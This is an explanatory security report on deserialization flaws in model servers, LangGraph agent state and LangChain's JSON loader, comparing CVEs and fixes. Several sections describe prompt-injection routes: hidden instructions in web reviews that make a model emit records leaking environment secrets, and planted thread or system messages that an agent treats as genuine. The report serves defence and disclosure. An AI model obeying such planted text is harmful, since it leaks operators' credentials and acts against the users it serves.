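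vLLM, another popular model server, had a series of similar flaws in 2025. Two involved Mooncake, an optional component that shares cached results between machines. In March the developers fixed CVE-2025-29783, in which vLLM unpickled messages from a socket open on all interfaces, in version 0.8.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025). Six weeks later they published a second advisory about pickle and Mooncake. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) gives the first flaw a severity of 9.0, on the assumption that the attacker is on a neighbouring network and has some access already. OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) gives the second the maximum of 10.0, which assumes neither. Servers without Mooncake were not vulnerable to either.

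Oligo reported another flaw, CVE-2025-30165, in vLLM's older engine (the part that runs the model). Lumelsky lists it as fixed because a newer, safe engine became the default, but that change didn't protect anyone who kept the old one.

In CVE-2025-47277, an operator could have configured vLLM correctly and still been exposed, because vLLM relied on a PyTorch component, TCPStore, that listened on all interfaces even when given a private address. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, according to OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv*, so vLLM's developers wrote a workaround that forces TCPStore to listen only on the private address.

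### Copied code

Oligo found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Lumelsky writes that Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. He attributes the flaw's spread to copying rather than carelessness, since open-source AI projects move quickly and often borrow designs from each other.

The evidence of copying is strong for SGLang, whose developers acknowledged it in the file. It is weaker for Llama Stack and NVIDIA, because two programmers who each use ZeroMQ's one-line function will write much the same code without seeing each other's work. Lumelsky's account shows only that Oligo first noticed the problem in Llama Stack, though some coverage treats Llama Stack as the origin. He names no file that vLLM's developers took from Meta.

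Copying explains why one project's fix didn't protect the next. Projects that share a library can all get a fix by updating it, but a copied file has to be fixed separately. Tools that warn about known vulnerabilities usually go by a package's name and version, so a CVE filed against vLLM wouldn't normally alert SGLang's users.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. This is an upper limit on the number of vulnerable servers, and probably a loose one, because the search could detect ZeroMQ but not what a program does with the messages. Oligo sells software that detects this kind of attack.

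To fix the vulnerability, Modular switched from pickle to MessagePack, a compact binary format similar to JSON. NVIDIA kept pickle but added an HMAC, the secret-key checksum that Python's developers suggest. Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable when Lumelsky wrote in November 2025, and he called SGLang's fixes incomplete.

### SGLang in 2026

Researchers kept finding pickle in other parts of SGLang.

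| Made public | Flaw | Where SGLang loaded pickle | What an attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | CVE-2026-3059 | Generation of images and other media | The feature turned on and its socket reachable |
| March | CVE-2026-3060 | The separate process for encoding inputs | The same |
| May | CVE-2026-7301 | The scheduler for media generation | The same |
| July | CVE-2026-14890 | A backup system for models made of many "expert" parts | The same |
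| July | CVE-2026-15969 | Adding a small adaptation to a running model | Access to the server's web interface |

Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the first two, which have a severity score of 9.8. A text-only server with default settings was not vulnerable to them, but with media generation on, the socket listened on all interfaces. The code ignored SGLang's setting for the address. Orca Security counted more than 20 places in SGLang that load pickles. Different people maintain the two vulnerable components. Orca had seen no attacks using these flaws by March.

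SGLang's maintainers didn't reply to Orca or CERT/CC before the flaws became public. CERT/CC later listed version 0.5.10 as the fix. In May, CERT/CC again had no reply from the maintainers and no patch, this time for CVE-2026-7301, which involved a socket that also listened on all interfaces by default (CERT/CC, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability*, 2026).

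By July SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with MessagePack. They had also added a setting to turn off pickle between processes, but pickle was still on by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) advised users to change the setting.

Two weeks later the default had not changed, and CERT/CC reported six more flaws. One was in a loader called SafeUnpickler, which relied on an incomplete denylist, an approach that had already failed for WebLogic. Another came from code that fell back to PyTorch's unrestricted loader when updating a model's weights from Hugging Face.

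Other model servers had the same problem that summer. KTransformers unpickled messages from a socket open on all interfaces, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026). LMDeploy checked that each message was of the expected type only after unpickling it, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, so the check came too late, as Java's cast to `Loan` does.

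### LeRobot and LMCache

CVE-2026-25874, a flaw in Hugging Face's open-source robotics software LeRobot, became public in April 2026. LeRobot can run its model on a policy server, which receives observations from a client program on the robot's side and sends back the actions the robot should take. Both ends unpickled what they received, without encryption or a check on the sender, so an attacker could run code on either. The Hacker News (2026) gives the severity as 9.3.

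LeRobot used gRPC, a system for remote calls, rather than ZeroMQ. gRPC messages normally have a fixed, data-only structure, but a field can hold arbitrary bytes, including a pickle. Hugging Face, which created safetensors, certainly knew the risk, but its robotics team still chose pickle for the messages.

OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected. Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists all versions before 0.6.0, so 0.6.0 presumably contains the fix. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25874* reproduces CISA's assessment, which records demonstration code but no attacks.

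LMCache stores intermediate results for vLLM and other model servers. On 7 October 2026, JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw with a severity of 9.8 in a mode that runs the cache as a separate server. No fixed version existed at the time. By default the server listened only on the local machine, but companies often share one cache between machines, and LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, made it listen on all network interfaces. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the official container images also ran the server with full administrator rights.

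LMCache encoded its messages in MessagePack, which other projects had adopted to avoid pickle. MessagePack holds plain values, but a program can also define extensions, which consist of a number followed by bytes that the program can interpret however it likes. LMCache passed the bytes of one extension to pickle, apparently to share references to graphics memory. It did this while still reading the message, before checking the message's type. Someone who saw only that LMCache used MessagePack would have thought it safe. LangGraph's formats for saved agent state have also had unsafe extensions.

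Version 0.5.6 fixed the flaw, and the advisory came out on 16 October. The developers replaced pickle with an allowlist of MessagePack types. They also changed the examples to listen locally and stopped running the containers with administrator rights, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). The same record classifies the flaw as missing authentication, so counts of CWE-502 omit it, just as they omit SAP's portal flaw.

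vuln.today's *Lmcache* found no public attack code. It lists another serious flaw in versions up to 0.5.5, CVE-2026-107204, in a web service that ran scripts for anyone who could reach it. Removing pickle doesn't help with that one.

No known attacks have used the LeRobot or LMCache flaws or the first batch of SGLang flaws, but this is weak reassurance because JFrog's advisory gives operators no way to tell whether someone has already attacked a server.

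### Comparing the fixes

The quickest fix is to have the socket listen only on the local machine. CERT/CC proposed this for SGLang's media generation, and Orca thought it would end remote attacks there even if pickle remained. But operators who add a second machine have to open the socket to the network again, perhaps by copying an example such as LMCache's. In LMDeploy's case, a local address might not have helped, because the caller could choose which machine the server received messages from.

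Authentication, such as NVIDIA's HMAC, suits servers spread over several machines and would also protect services like LMCache's script runner. But every process with the key can still run code on the others, so an attacker who breaks into one machine can probably move on to the rest. Authentication is also easily lost when a developer copies the lines that receive a message but not the code that creates and distributes the key.

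Data-only messages protect a server even if its operator exposes the socket by mistake, though the operator should still control who can send requests. They are also the only one of these fixes that still works well when another project copies the code, because the copied decoder cannot load a pickle. This depends on leaving out any way to fall back to pickle. CERT/CC's proposed patch for SGLang also switched to MessagePack, but it kept pickle for messages that the new decoder couldn't read, and Orca rated that half of the patch as only partial. vLLM's decoder, shown in vLLM's *serial_utils*, still has extensions for pickle but refuses them unless someone turns on a setting with "insecure" in its name, a safeguard that LMCache lacked.

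None of this would have reached SGLang automatically, because its developers had copied vLLM's file while it still contained the flaw. A change to ZeroMQ's Python library could have reached it. If `recv_pyobj` refused to unpickle anything unless the programmer explicitly allowed it, as `numpy.load` now does, every project that used the function would have found out when it next updated the library, including those that had copied the call. The change would also have affected Llama Stack and LMDeploy, but not LeRobot or SGLang's media generation, whose code called pickle directly. Those two projects would each need an automatic check that rejects new code containing a pickle load, and SGLang would first have to remove more than 20 existing loads.

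## Saved agent state in LangGraph

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and calls tools, such as a database search or an email account. The work may take hours or depend on a person's answer, so the program has to save its progress. The pickled messages inside a model server exist only briefly, but an agent's saved state can stay for months in a database where other people may be able to alter it.

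LangGraph is a framework for building agents from LangChain, the company that also makes the LangChain framework. The security firm Check Point puts LangGraph's downloads at about 46.5 million a month. Three vulnerabilities in how LangGraph loads saved state were published between November 2025 and June 2026.

### What an agent saves

Suppose the library has an agent that handles renewals. A reader asks to keep *Middlemarch* for another month, but the agent finds that someone else is waiting for it, so a librarian has to decide. The program saves its state and stops. When the librarian approves the renewal the next morning, the program loads the state, perhaps on a different machine, and continues from the same point.

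LangGraph saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, after each step of the agent's work. The checkpoints from one conversation or task make up a thread. Programs use checkpoints to continue a conversation, recover from a failure or go back to an earlier point. If several steps run at the same time and one fails, LangGraph keeps the results of the others so that the agent doesn't have to repeat them, according to LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), which describes the library that handles saving.

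A snapshot applies only to its own thread. For long-term memory, LangGraph has a separate "store" that all of an agent's threads can use, for example to remember that this reader prefers large print.

Snapshots usually go into a database. LangChain recommends PostgreSQL, a database server, for production and SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file, for development. LangGraph also has components for Redis and MongoDB. Old snapshots accumulate unless someone deletes them.

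Much of this data is text, but the messages are objects that record, for example, who wrote each one and which tool the agent called. Programmers add their own classes, such as the library's `Loan`. UiPath, which sells automation software, saves objects that describe the task an agent is waiting for. A developer who posts as aecote92 saved exceptions, the objects Python creates when an error occurs.

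LangGraph saves all of this automatically after every step. What the programmer will put there isn't fixed in advance, so the serializer writes the names of classes next to their values. It normally uses MessagePack, with extensions for types that MessagePack lacks. These extensions hold the names and values directly, whereas LMCache's extension holds a pickle.

### Three advisories

| Flaw | Made public | Severity | Format | Does the fix restrict loading by default? |
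|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | November 2025 | 7.4 | JSON, as a fallback | Yes, from version 3.0 of langgraph-checkpoint |
| CVE-2026-28277 | March 2026 | 6.8 | MessagePack, the normal format | No |
| CVE-2026-48775 | May 2026, with a CVE number in June | 6.8 | JSON again | Yes, from version 4.1.1 |

The first flaw arose because the serializer switched to JSON when MessagePack couldn't encode a value. LangGraph's JSON had type tags, and the loader imported whatever function or class a tag named and called it with the supplied values. An attacker could include something that looked like a tag in ordinary user data. If the application saved that data in JSON mode, it ran the named function the next time it loaded the thread. The attacker needed no direct access to the database, because the application wrote the data there.

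A plain chat message was probably not enough for an attack, because text that looks like a tag is still only text inside the JSON. The risk was greater for applications that save structured data from outside, such as the fields of a web request.

Version 3.0 builds custom objects from JSON only if the programmer has put their classes on an allowlist, and it discourages saving in JSON mode. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), says the upgrade needs no code changes, but this wasn't true for everyone. In the forum thread *JsonPlusSerializer does not serialize exceptions*, aecote92 reports that objects were now restored properly only if their classes inherited from a particular LangChain class, which exceptions can't do. MongoDB's component gave users no way to pass the allowlist to the serializer, according to MongoDB's *[LangGraph] Upgrade API used for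 serialization to allow input of allowed_json_modules*, so they couldn't permit even a harmless class until MongoDB changed the component.

The second flaw was in the normal format. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, traces it to an extension that held a module's name, the name of an item in that module, and a value. The loader imported the module and called the item with the value, much as the pickle machine does.

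LangGraph's developers added an allowlist for this too, but left it off. By default the loader still builds any type and logs a warning if nobody has registered it. A programmer can pass a list of permitted classes, or turn on strict mode with an environment variable:

```
LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK=true
```

Strict mode always permits a fixed set of types, including dates, exact decimal numbers, IP addresses and some of LangGraph's own classes. LangGraph works out the rest from the program. If the programmer declares that the agent's state contains a `Loan`, LangGraph adds `Loan` and the types of its fields, along with common message classes. PickleBall derives its lists of permitted types in a similar way.

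This automatic list works only if the component that connects to the database supports it. If not, LangGraph may skip enforcement and log a warning, according to the maintainers' advisory in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026). Custom code for decoding extensions can also bypass the list.

Check Point tells users to update and describes all the flaws in its report as fixed. For this flaw, updating without the setting changes little except the log. OSV's record of the same flaw, *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026), lists no known patch, which is arguably a better description for users who keep the defaults. The description of version 4.3.2, released on 14 November 2026, still warns that the serializer allows any Python type by default and advises new applications to turn on strict mode.

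Strict mode is probably left off because it changes what existing agents get back. *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json* reports that UiPath's customers saw a warning about UiPath's classes each time an agent resumed. Listing those classes would have removed the warning, but any list also switches on strict mode, and the customers' own unlisted objects would then have come back as plain dictionaries. A program that expects a `Loan` and gets a dictionary may fail later, with an agent's work half done. UiPath also found that LangGraph's development server silently ignored the list in its configuration file, even when the list was obviously invalid. Keras also silently ignored safe mode for older files.

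The third flaw was again in JSON loading, despite version 3.0's allowlist. According to the advisory reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), altered data could make the loader build objects the application didn't expect and possibly run code. Before version 4.1.1, the saved data could also influence how the loader built an object. That version allows the loader only to call the class's ordinary constructor with the stored values as arguments.

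This restriction is on by default and causes few problems, because LangGraph had already stopped writing data that needed the old behaviour. It does affect some state saved before October 2025 whose classes have since changed. The loader used to fall back on building these objects without checking their values, and now returns a dictionary instead.

Porat wrote in June 2026 that the JSON route does not lead to code execution. The maintainers' advisory, published three weeks earlier, says it could, as does their advisory on the first flaw.

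### Does write access already mean defeat?

LangGraph's maintainers call both 2026 flaws "defense in depth" issues, meaning that each fix adds a layer of protection in case another one fails. They argue that an attacker must already be able to change data in the store, which would itself be a serious incident in most deployments. They knew of no attacks and no practical way to carry one out. They acknowledge that code execution makes such an incident worse, because the attacker also gains the passwords and cloud credentials that the running program can use.

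The argument is strongest when only the application can write to its database. Even then, an agent's machine often holds more than its database does. Check Point lists customer records, language model keys and access to internal networks. Someone who could previously alter a conversation can now use all of these, so write access to the store is quite different from control of the agent.

LangGraph can cache the results of individual steps, and before version 4.0.0 of langgraph-checkpoint the cache fell back to pickle when MessagePack failed. OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) gives this flaw, CVE-2026-27794, a severity of 6.6. It lists two ways in, a Redis server with weak or no authentication and a cache that other customers or services can reach. In either case, an attacker could write to the cache without first breaking into LangGraph or its database. Caching is off by default, and since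 the fix the pickle fallback is too.

Zero Day Initiative's *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) scores the same cache flaw 8.1. This score differs from OSV's only in the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, since OSV assumes high privileges and Zero Day Initiative assumes none. Similarly, the MessagePack flaw has scores of both 6.8 and 7.2 because one is for an attacker on a neighbouring network and the other is for an attacker anywhere. None of these scores can be right for every deployment, because LangGraph's developers don't control who can reach a customer's database.

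When several customers share a system, they all write to the store constantly, but through the application, which chooses how to encode what they send. Access checks between customers can fail. In October 2026 a flaw in LangGraph's toolkit for client programs, CVE-2026-104873, let one logged-in user read, change or delete another's resources if the application had configured its access checks in a particular way, according to vuln.today's *Langgraph*. This flaw alone doesn't let an attacker write arbitrary bytes to the database, so it wouldn't have been enough to exploit the MessagePack flaw.

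The first flaw needed no such access. A customer could use the application to plant the data in their own thread, and the code would run on a server that also handled other customers' threads. The maintainers didn't describe this flaw as a defense-in-depth issue, and they gave it a higher severity score than the two that followed.

Porat's attack also did not require writing to the store. It started with an SQL injection, a flaw in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. The flaw, CVE-2025-67644, was in the function that searches old snapshots in LangGraph's SQLite component. An attacker could add a made-up snapshot to the search results, and LangGraph would load it like any other. The attack worked only if the application let users control the search filter. The Redis component had a similar flaw. LangChain's hosted service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable to this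 attack.

Porat's team reported all this on 19 November 2025, and LangChain fixed the SQLite flaw on 10 December. The maintainers wrote in March that they knew of no practical route. By then, the December fix had closed this one for anyone who had updated. Porat credits the maintainers with responding quickly.

As the maintainers say, each 2026 flaw needs something else to go wrong first. But within a few months, one flaw in LangGraph let users plant data through the application, and another removed the need to write to the database. This seems a good reason to make strict mode the default, at least for new programs, even if 6.8 is a fair score for the MessagePack flaw on its own.

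### Other frameworks and vector indexes

Microsoft's Agent Framework had a flaw in the same feature, according to Forkast. An attacker could trigger it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. One user planted the harmful data, and it ran when another user's session went back to an earlier snapshot. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the framework was generally available and paid a $10,000 reward, but issued no CVE number. If the account is accurate, this attacker also got the data stored without direct access to the database.

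Microsoft's framework loads its saved state with a restricted pickle loader. A June 2026 change to its documentation, recorded in GitHub's *docs* (2026), calls the loader's allowlist "defense-in-depth, not a security boundary" and makes developers responsible for securing the storage. Google's security team took much the same view of Keras safe mode.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) instead switched its session database from pickle to JSON in version 1.22.0. According to ADK's *Session database schema migration*, old databases continue to work, though a later version may require the new layout. They keep using pickle until their owners run Google's conversion script. The script presumably has to unpickle the old records, so it needs the same care as Hugging Face's conversion service.

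Agents also keep memory in vector indexes, which store a list of numbers for each passage of text so that a program can find passages with a similar meaning. LangChain's connection to FAISS, Meta's library for such searches, saves an index as two files. One holds the numbers in FAISS's own format, and the other is a pickle with the passages and their identifiers. Loading an index may therefore run code, although the index needs to hold only numbers and text.

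Since 2024, LangChain's function for loading these files has required the programmer to set `allow_dangerous_deserialization=True`. A second function, which loads an index from bytes instead of files, lacked this check until the report of CVE-2024-5998. The setting's name is a clear warning, but programmers must set it to load any saved index, even one the same program wrote a minute earlier, so setting it becomes routine. NumPy users with ordinary arrays never need `allow_pickle`, so an unexpected request for it is more informative.

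### Planted text

A data-only format would not stop someone from changing what the agent reads. For example, CVE-2026-44504 affected versions 0.9.0 to 0.9.6 of Aegra, an open-source server that can replace LangChain's hosted service. A logged-in user who knew the ID of another user's thread could read its saved state, run the agent in it and add messages to it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2328* (2026), thread IDs leaked through web addresses, logs and shared links. Version 0.9.7 checks who owns the thread.

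If the library ran its agent on Aegra, another reader could have added a message to the *Middlemarch* conversation saying that the librarian had already agreed. This would require only valid text, not a hostile object, and the language model would receive the message as part of the conversation's history.

Planted text is less reliable than hostile code. It works only if the model follows it, and the model can act only through the agent's tools. Hostile code runs regardless of the model's output and can read passwords that are never given to the model. But planted text can be easier to get into the saved state. Aegra's flaw has a severity of 8.6, higher than any of the three LangGraph flaws, because any logged-in user could exploit it.

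Check Point contrasts code execution with prompt injection that affects a single session. Long-term memory weakens that contrast, because a false statement in a store can influence every later conversation that uses the store. The agent itself may save such a statement after reading it on a web page, and an allowlist of classes would not prevent this.

Signing the saved state would detect changes made directly in the database, but not harmful text that the application accepted and signed. To guard against such text, the application has to check who owns each thread, record where each memory came from, and limit what the agent's tools can do. Human approval helps only if the program also checks it outside the saved state. Otherwise, someone who can edit the state may be able to change the action after the librarian approves it.

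## Framework objects rebuilt from JSON in LangChain

The LangChain framework supplies parts for programs that use language models, such as messages, prompts and connections to model providers. Its core package, langchain-core, can save these parts as JSON and load them again. Loading this JSON, unlike loading a pickle file, doesn't call whatever Python function the file names. But the file still names the classes to build and supplies their arguments, which has led to three vulnerabilities in LangChain's saving and loading code and one in a related product.

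### A reserved key that marks an object

Suppose the library's renewals agent has sent a reader a message, and the program saves it. In plain words, the saved record looks like this:

```
marker: this record is a LangChain object
kind: an object to build
class: AIMessage, in langchain_core's code for messages
arguments: the text "Middlemarch is due on 5 December"
```

LangChain marks its saved objects in JSON with a reserved key, `lc`. The class name saved with each object serves as a type tag, as in Jackson's default typing. According to LangChain's *load*, LangChain saves an object this way only if its class explicitly allows it, to prevent accidental saves. LangChain also keeps a table of class names and where their code is now, because some classes have moved between versions and old files still use the old names.

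A second kind of marked record stands for a secret, such as the key needed to connect to a model provider. LangChain saves only the key's name, so that people who read the file cannot see the key, and the loader can fill in the value. Until December 2025, the loader looked for the value by default in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. Companies often keep database passwords and cloud credentials there.

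The loader goes through the JSON, including records inside other records, and treats each one as follows:

1. If the record has no marker, the loader returns it as plain data.
2. If the marked record stands for a secret, the loader puts the secret's value in its place.
3. If the marked record stands for an object, the loader checks that the class is permitted and calls its constructor with the arguments from the record.

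LangChain's loader calls a class's constructor, which Java deserialization skips, so the class's own checks on its values run. So does anything else in the constructor, such as opening a network connection.

### User data that came back as an object

LangChain's messages have free-form fields for extra data, such as details that a model provider returns with a reply. Data in these fields could contain the reserved key. LangChain's saving functions should have escaped such data, which means changing it so that the loader would treat it as ordinary data. They left it unchanged, so the loader couldn't distinguish it from one of LangChain's own records.

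The flaw, CVE-2025-68664, became public on 23 December 2025 with a severity of 9.3, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). Yarden Porat, who also found the SQL route into LangGraph, had reported it on 4 December. Writing on the website of the security firm Cyata (2025), Porat describes auditing the loader first and only later noticing that the saving functions lacked a step, which had been missing for about two and a half years. LangChain paid Porat $4,000, having never before paid a reward of more than $125.

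Neither loading only trusted data nor signing it would have helped, because the program had saved the planted record itself.

The main harm was theft of secrets. An attacker could plant a record that named an environment variable, and the loader would replace the record with the variable's value. The secret leaked if the program then showed the result to the attacker or gave it to a model whose replies the attacker could read. Porat also found a permitted class whose constructor sends a network request, which could send a secret out even if the attacker never saw any output.

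An attacker could also make the loader build other classes with arguments the attacker chooses, but only classes from packages by LangChain or its partners. The maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) reproduces, lists three packages, none from a partner. That list seems incomplete, because Porat's includes packages for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, and the class that sends a request comes from one of these. Most of the permitted constructors do nothing harmful.

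Porat did not manage to run code directly, but an indirect route was possible because the permitted classes included prompts that use the template engine Jinja2. Such a prompt can run code, but only when the program later fills it in.

The score of 9.3 is consistent with this, since it is based on a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) made its own assessment in January 2026. Its ratings, in *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), give a score of 8.2 and differ only in treating the harm as confined to the vulnerable software. The higher score seems fairer, because stolen keys usually give access to other systems.

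### How model output could carry a record

An attacker did not need access to the application's storage, or even an account. For example, if the renewals agent also reads book reviews on the web, someone could hide instructions for the model in a review. The model could then follow them and return structured data with a marked record in a free-form field of its reply. If the program reports its progress to a web page through one of LangChain's older streaming functions, LangChain saves the reply and loads it again almost immediately, and the loader acts on the record.

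Porat told SiliconANGLE (2025) that agent frameworks often store, stream and rebuild data that came from a prompt, which lets a single prompt reach a lot of code. LangChain's maintainers call model output the most common way to attack this flaw. They cite no real attack, so they probably mean the most likely way.

The attack works only if the model follows the hidden instructions and the program uses one of the affected features. The record also has to arrive as structured data instead of text, as with LangGraph's first flaw.

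Porat counts 12 of these in the advisory, in two groups. Some features, such as the older streaming functions and a class that keeps chat history, save data and reload it themselves. Others load data that may come from elsewhere, such as cached model replies, stored documents or prompts from the Hub, LangChain's public collection. Escaping fully protects only the first group. In the second, whoever writes the JSON can include the marker, so LangChain also had to restrict the loader.

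### The December fix and what it broke

Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of langchain-core made four changes.

| Change | What it prevents | Who had to edit their code |
|---|---|---|
| When saving, LangChain wraps ordinary data that contains the reserved key, and the loader unwraps it as plain data | Planted records in data that LangChain saves | Nobody, as far as the advisory describes |
| By default, the loader builds only classes on a "core" allowlist | Building partners' classes, including the one that sends a request | People who load classes of their own, and probably people who load partners' models |
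| The loader no longer reads secrets from environment variables by default | Theft of passwords and keys | People who relied on the loader to fill in keys |
| A check on each object's arguments rejects Jinja2 templates | Prompts that run code when the program fills them in | People with saved Jinja2 prompts |

An attacker who adds the wrapper to a planted record gains nothing, because the loader returns whatever is inside as plain data. But LangChain adds the wrapper when it saves data, so records saved by older versions don't have one. The updated loader presumably still acts on any of these that an attacker had already planted. The other three changes limit what such a record can do.

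The maintainers said the update would break some uses but told most users they needed no changes. They listed the classes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among the objects that would still load. This contradicts their description of the "core" allowlist, which covers only classes in langchain-core. LangChain's current documentation puts partners' models on a wider list called "all", so people who had saved such a model probably got an error when loading it.

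Most of the ways around the new defaults are fairly narrow. A programmer can permit one class by naming it, as in Psych, and can pass the loader only the secrets an object needs instead of giving it access to every environment variable. The maintainers' suggested way to load a Jinja2 prompt is cruder because it turns off the whole check on arguments, though their example also limits the load to a single class.

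A programmer can add entries to LangChain's table of class names, for example for a class in their own package. According to LangChain's documentation, the default allowlist then permits every class added this way.

### The same flaw in JavaScript

Porat's report led to a second advisory the same day, for LangChain's JavaScript library. The flaw, CVE-2025-68665, has a severity score of 8.6. OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) traces it to the method JavaScript calls when converting a LangChain object to JSON. That method also failed to escape the reserved key. Versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of the core package fixed the flaw.

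In JavaScript, the classes an attacker can choose depend on "import maps", lists of available classes that the program can extend. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025), attackers could steal environment variables only if the setting that lets the loader read them was on. The fix turned that setting off by default and added the same kind of wrapper as in Python.

SecDim, a company that teaches secure coding, thought this left the underlying problem unsolved. SecDim's *LangChain load() is basically eval()* (2026) points out that the wrapper protects only data that LangChain itself saved, while the loader still acts on any marked record that reaches it from elsewhere. SecDim would split the loader into three functions. The first would only read the JSON, the second would check the result against a policy on classes, arguments and secrets, and the third would build objects from data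 that passed the check.

The title exaggerates, because `eval` runs any JavaScript, while LangChain's loader can build only the classes it can find. The proposal is still good, because it would finish checking the data before any constructor ran and require the programmer to write down which arguments are acceptable. The argument check in LangChain's Python version could do some of this, since a programmer can replace it with a stricter one, but the default check looks only for Jinja2.

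SecDim also asked for two smaller changes, a strong warning and a new name, `dangerousLoad`. By November 2026, the documentation for LangChain's `load` in JavaScript had the warning, but the function had not been renamed.

### Old features with the widest list

The December allowlist was a default, so it applied only where code did not choose another list. Some of LangChain's own older features, namely the two streaming functions and the chat history class from the December advisory, chose the "all" list. PyTorch's restricted loader has the same gap when a library such as flair turns it off, but here LangChain had overridden its own default.

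This became CVE-2026-44843 on 8 May 2026, with a severity of 8.2. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) lists four conditions for an application to be exposed:

- It accepts structured data, such as JSON, from outside.
- It does not reduce that data to a fixed, harmless form before passing it to LangChain.
- The attacker's nested records survive in the inputs or outputs that LangChain keeps.
- The application uses one of the three old features.

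An application that turns each request into plain text is therefore unlikely to be at risk. The library's agent would be safe if it took only the text of a reader's message, but might not be if it passed along a whole JSON request.

The maintainers list planted messages as the first consequence. An attacker's record could be loaded as a message from the model or as a system message, which normally holds the developer's instructions. The chat history class would store it with the real messages, and the model would receive it in later turns. The maintainers also mention leaked credentials and requests to the attacker's server, if the loader can reach a class that does these things when instantiated.

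Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fixed the flaw. They also fixed a faulty check in the December escaping that had let some planted records through without a wrapper. Porat was among those who reported it. LangChain deprecated all three old features for the first time and directed users to newer ones. Like Jackson's old setting, the deprecated features still work.

### What "allowed" does not guarantee

A Python programmer can now choose between several allowlists.

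| Setting | What the loader may build | LangChain's advice for data from strangers |
|---|---|---|
| A list of classes | Only those classes | Recommended |
| "messages" | Chat messages | Safe |
| "core", the default | Messages, documents, prompts and other classes in langchain-core | Unsafe |
| "all" | All of these, plus partners' models | Unsafe |

An allowlist limits which classes the loader may use, but according to LangChain's documentation, it "does not sandbox the allowed classes themselves". The file's author can still call any permitted constructor with arguments of their choice and trigger whatever it does.

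The clearest example requires no bug. A chat model's class accepts a server address so that companies can send requests through their own systems. If the library loaded a saved model with an attacker's address in it, users' questions would go to the attacker, perhaps along with the key for the model provider. The attacker's server could also write the replies, and so direct the agent. LangChain regards this as expected behaviour because the loader has restored the configuration as saved. Its documentation describes saved objects as "executable configuration".

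This is still much safer than pickle, because LangChain's loader accepts only classes on a list and checks a class's location before importing anything. To run code, an attacker needs a permitted class that can be made to run it, which is why the Jinja2 prompts mattered. However, the file's contents, rather than the program, still determine which permitted class is loaded.

Even the "messages" list gives the file some choice over which class gets built. The listed classes run no risky code when the loader builds them, so LangChain's advice is right about that danger. But the list presumably includes system messages, in which case a stranger could still pass off a user's message as a developer's instruction. A program can avoid this by naming the one class it expects, or by building the message itself and taking only the text from outside.

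### Prompts from strangers

LangSmith, LangChain's service for monitoring applications and managing their prompts, includes the public Hub, from which developers can fetch a prompt with one line of code. A prompt there may be a saved LangChain object that includes a model's settings. The client software rebuilt such prompts the same way whether they came from a colleague or a stranger. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) gives this flaw, CVE-2026-45134, a severity of 7.1. According to GCVE (2026), CISA's assessment of 2 June recorded no attacks.

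The fixed versions, 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript, do not fetch another owner's public prompt unless the programmer sets an option whose name begins with "dangerously". Programmers who use only their own organisation's prompts never see this warning, so it is better placed than the one in LangChain's FAISS component, which appears even when a program loads its own index. The maintainers tell other programmers to review the prompt itself before setting the option, not just the account that published it. They also warn that an organisation's own prompts are only as safe as the accounts that can edit them.

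An older pair of functions for loading prompts read a configuration that could name files to include, though not a class to load, and opened whatever files it named. DepScope's *langchain-core* reproduces an advisory describing how an attacker could use this to read text, JSON and YAML files from the machine. LangChain plans to remove the functions in version 2.0.0 and recommends the loader with allowlists instead.

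No further advisory about that loader seems to have been published between May and early December 2026. LangChain released version 1.8.4 of the core package on 19 November, according to Releasebot's *LangChain Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In May the maintainers said that future versions would require programmers to specify which objects to permit, but in October the documentation still listed "core" as the default.

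## Prompt templates and configuration files that run as programs

LangChain blocked Jinja2 templates in saved prompts in December 2025. Model files and datasets can also contain Jinja2 templates, and several projects have run these without any restriction.

### Gaps, loops and conditions

A prompt template is text with gaps that a program fills in before sending the text to a language model. In Jinja2, a template for the library's reminders might look like this:

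```
Dear {{ reader }},
{% for loan in loans %}
{{ loan.title }} is due on {{ loan.due }}.
{% if loan.late %}Please return it soon.{% endif %}
{% endfor %}
```

The program supplies the reader's name and a list of loans. Jinja2 replaces the expressions in double braces with their values, repeats the middle part for each loan and adds the request only for late loans. The result is plain text.

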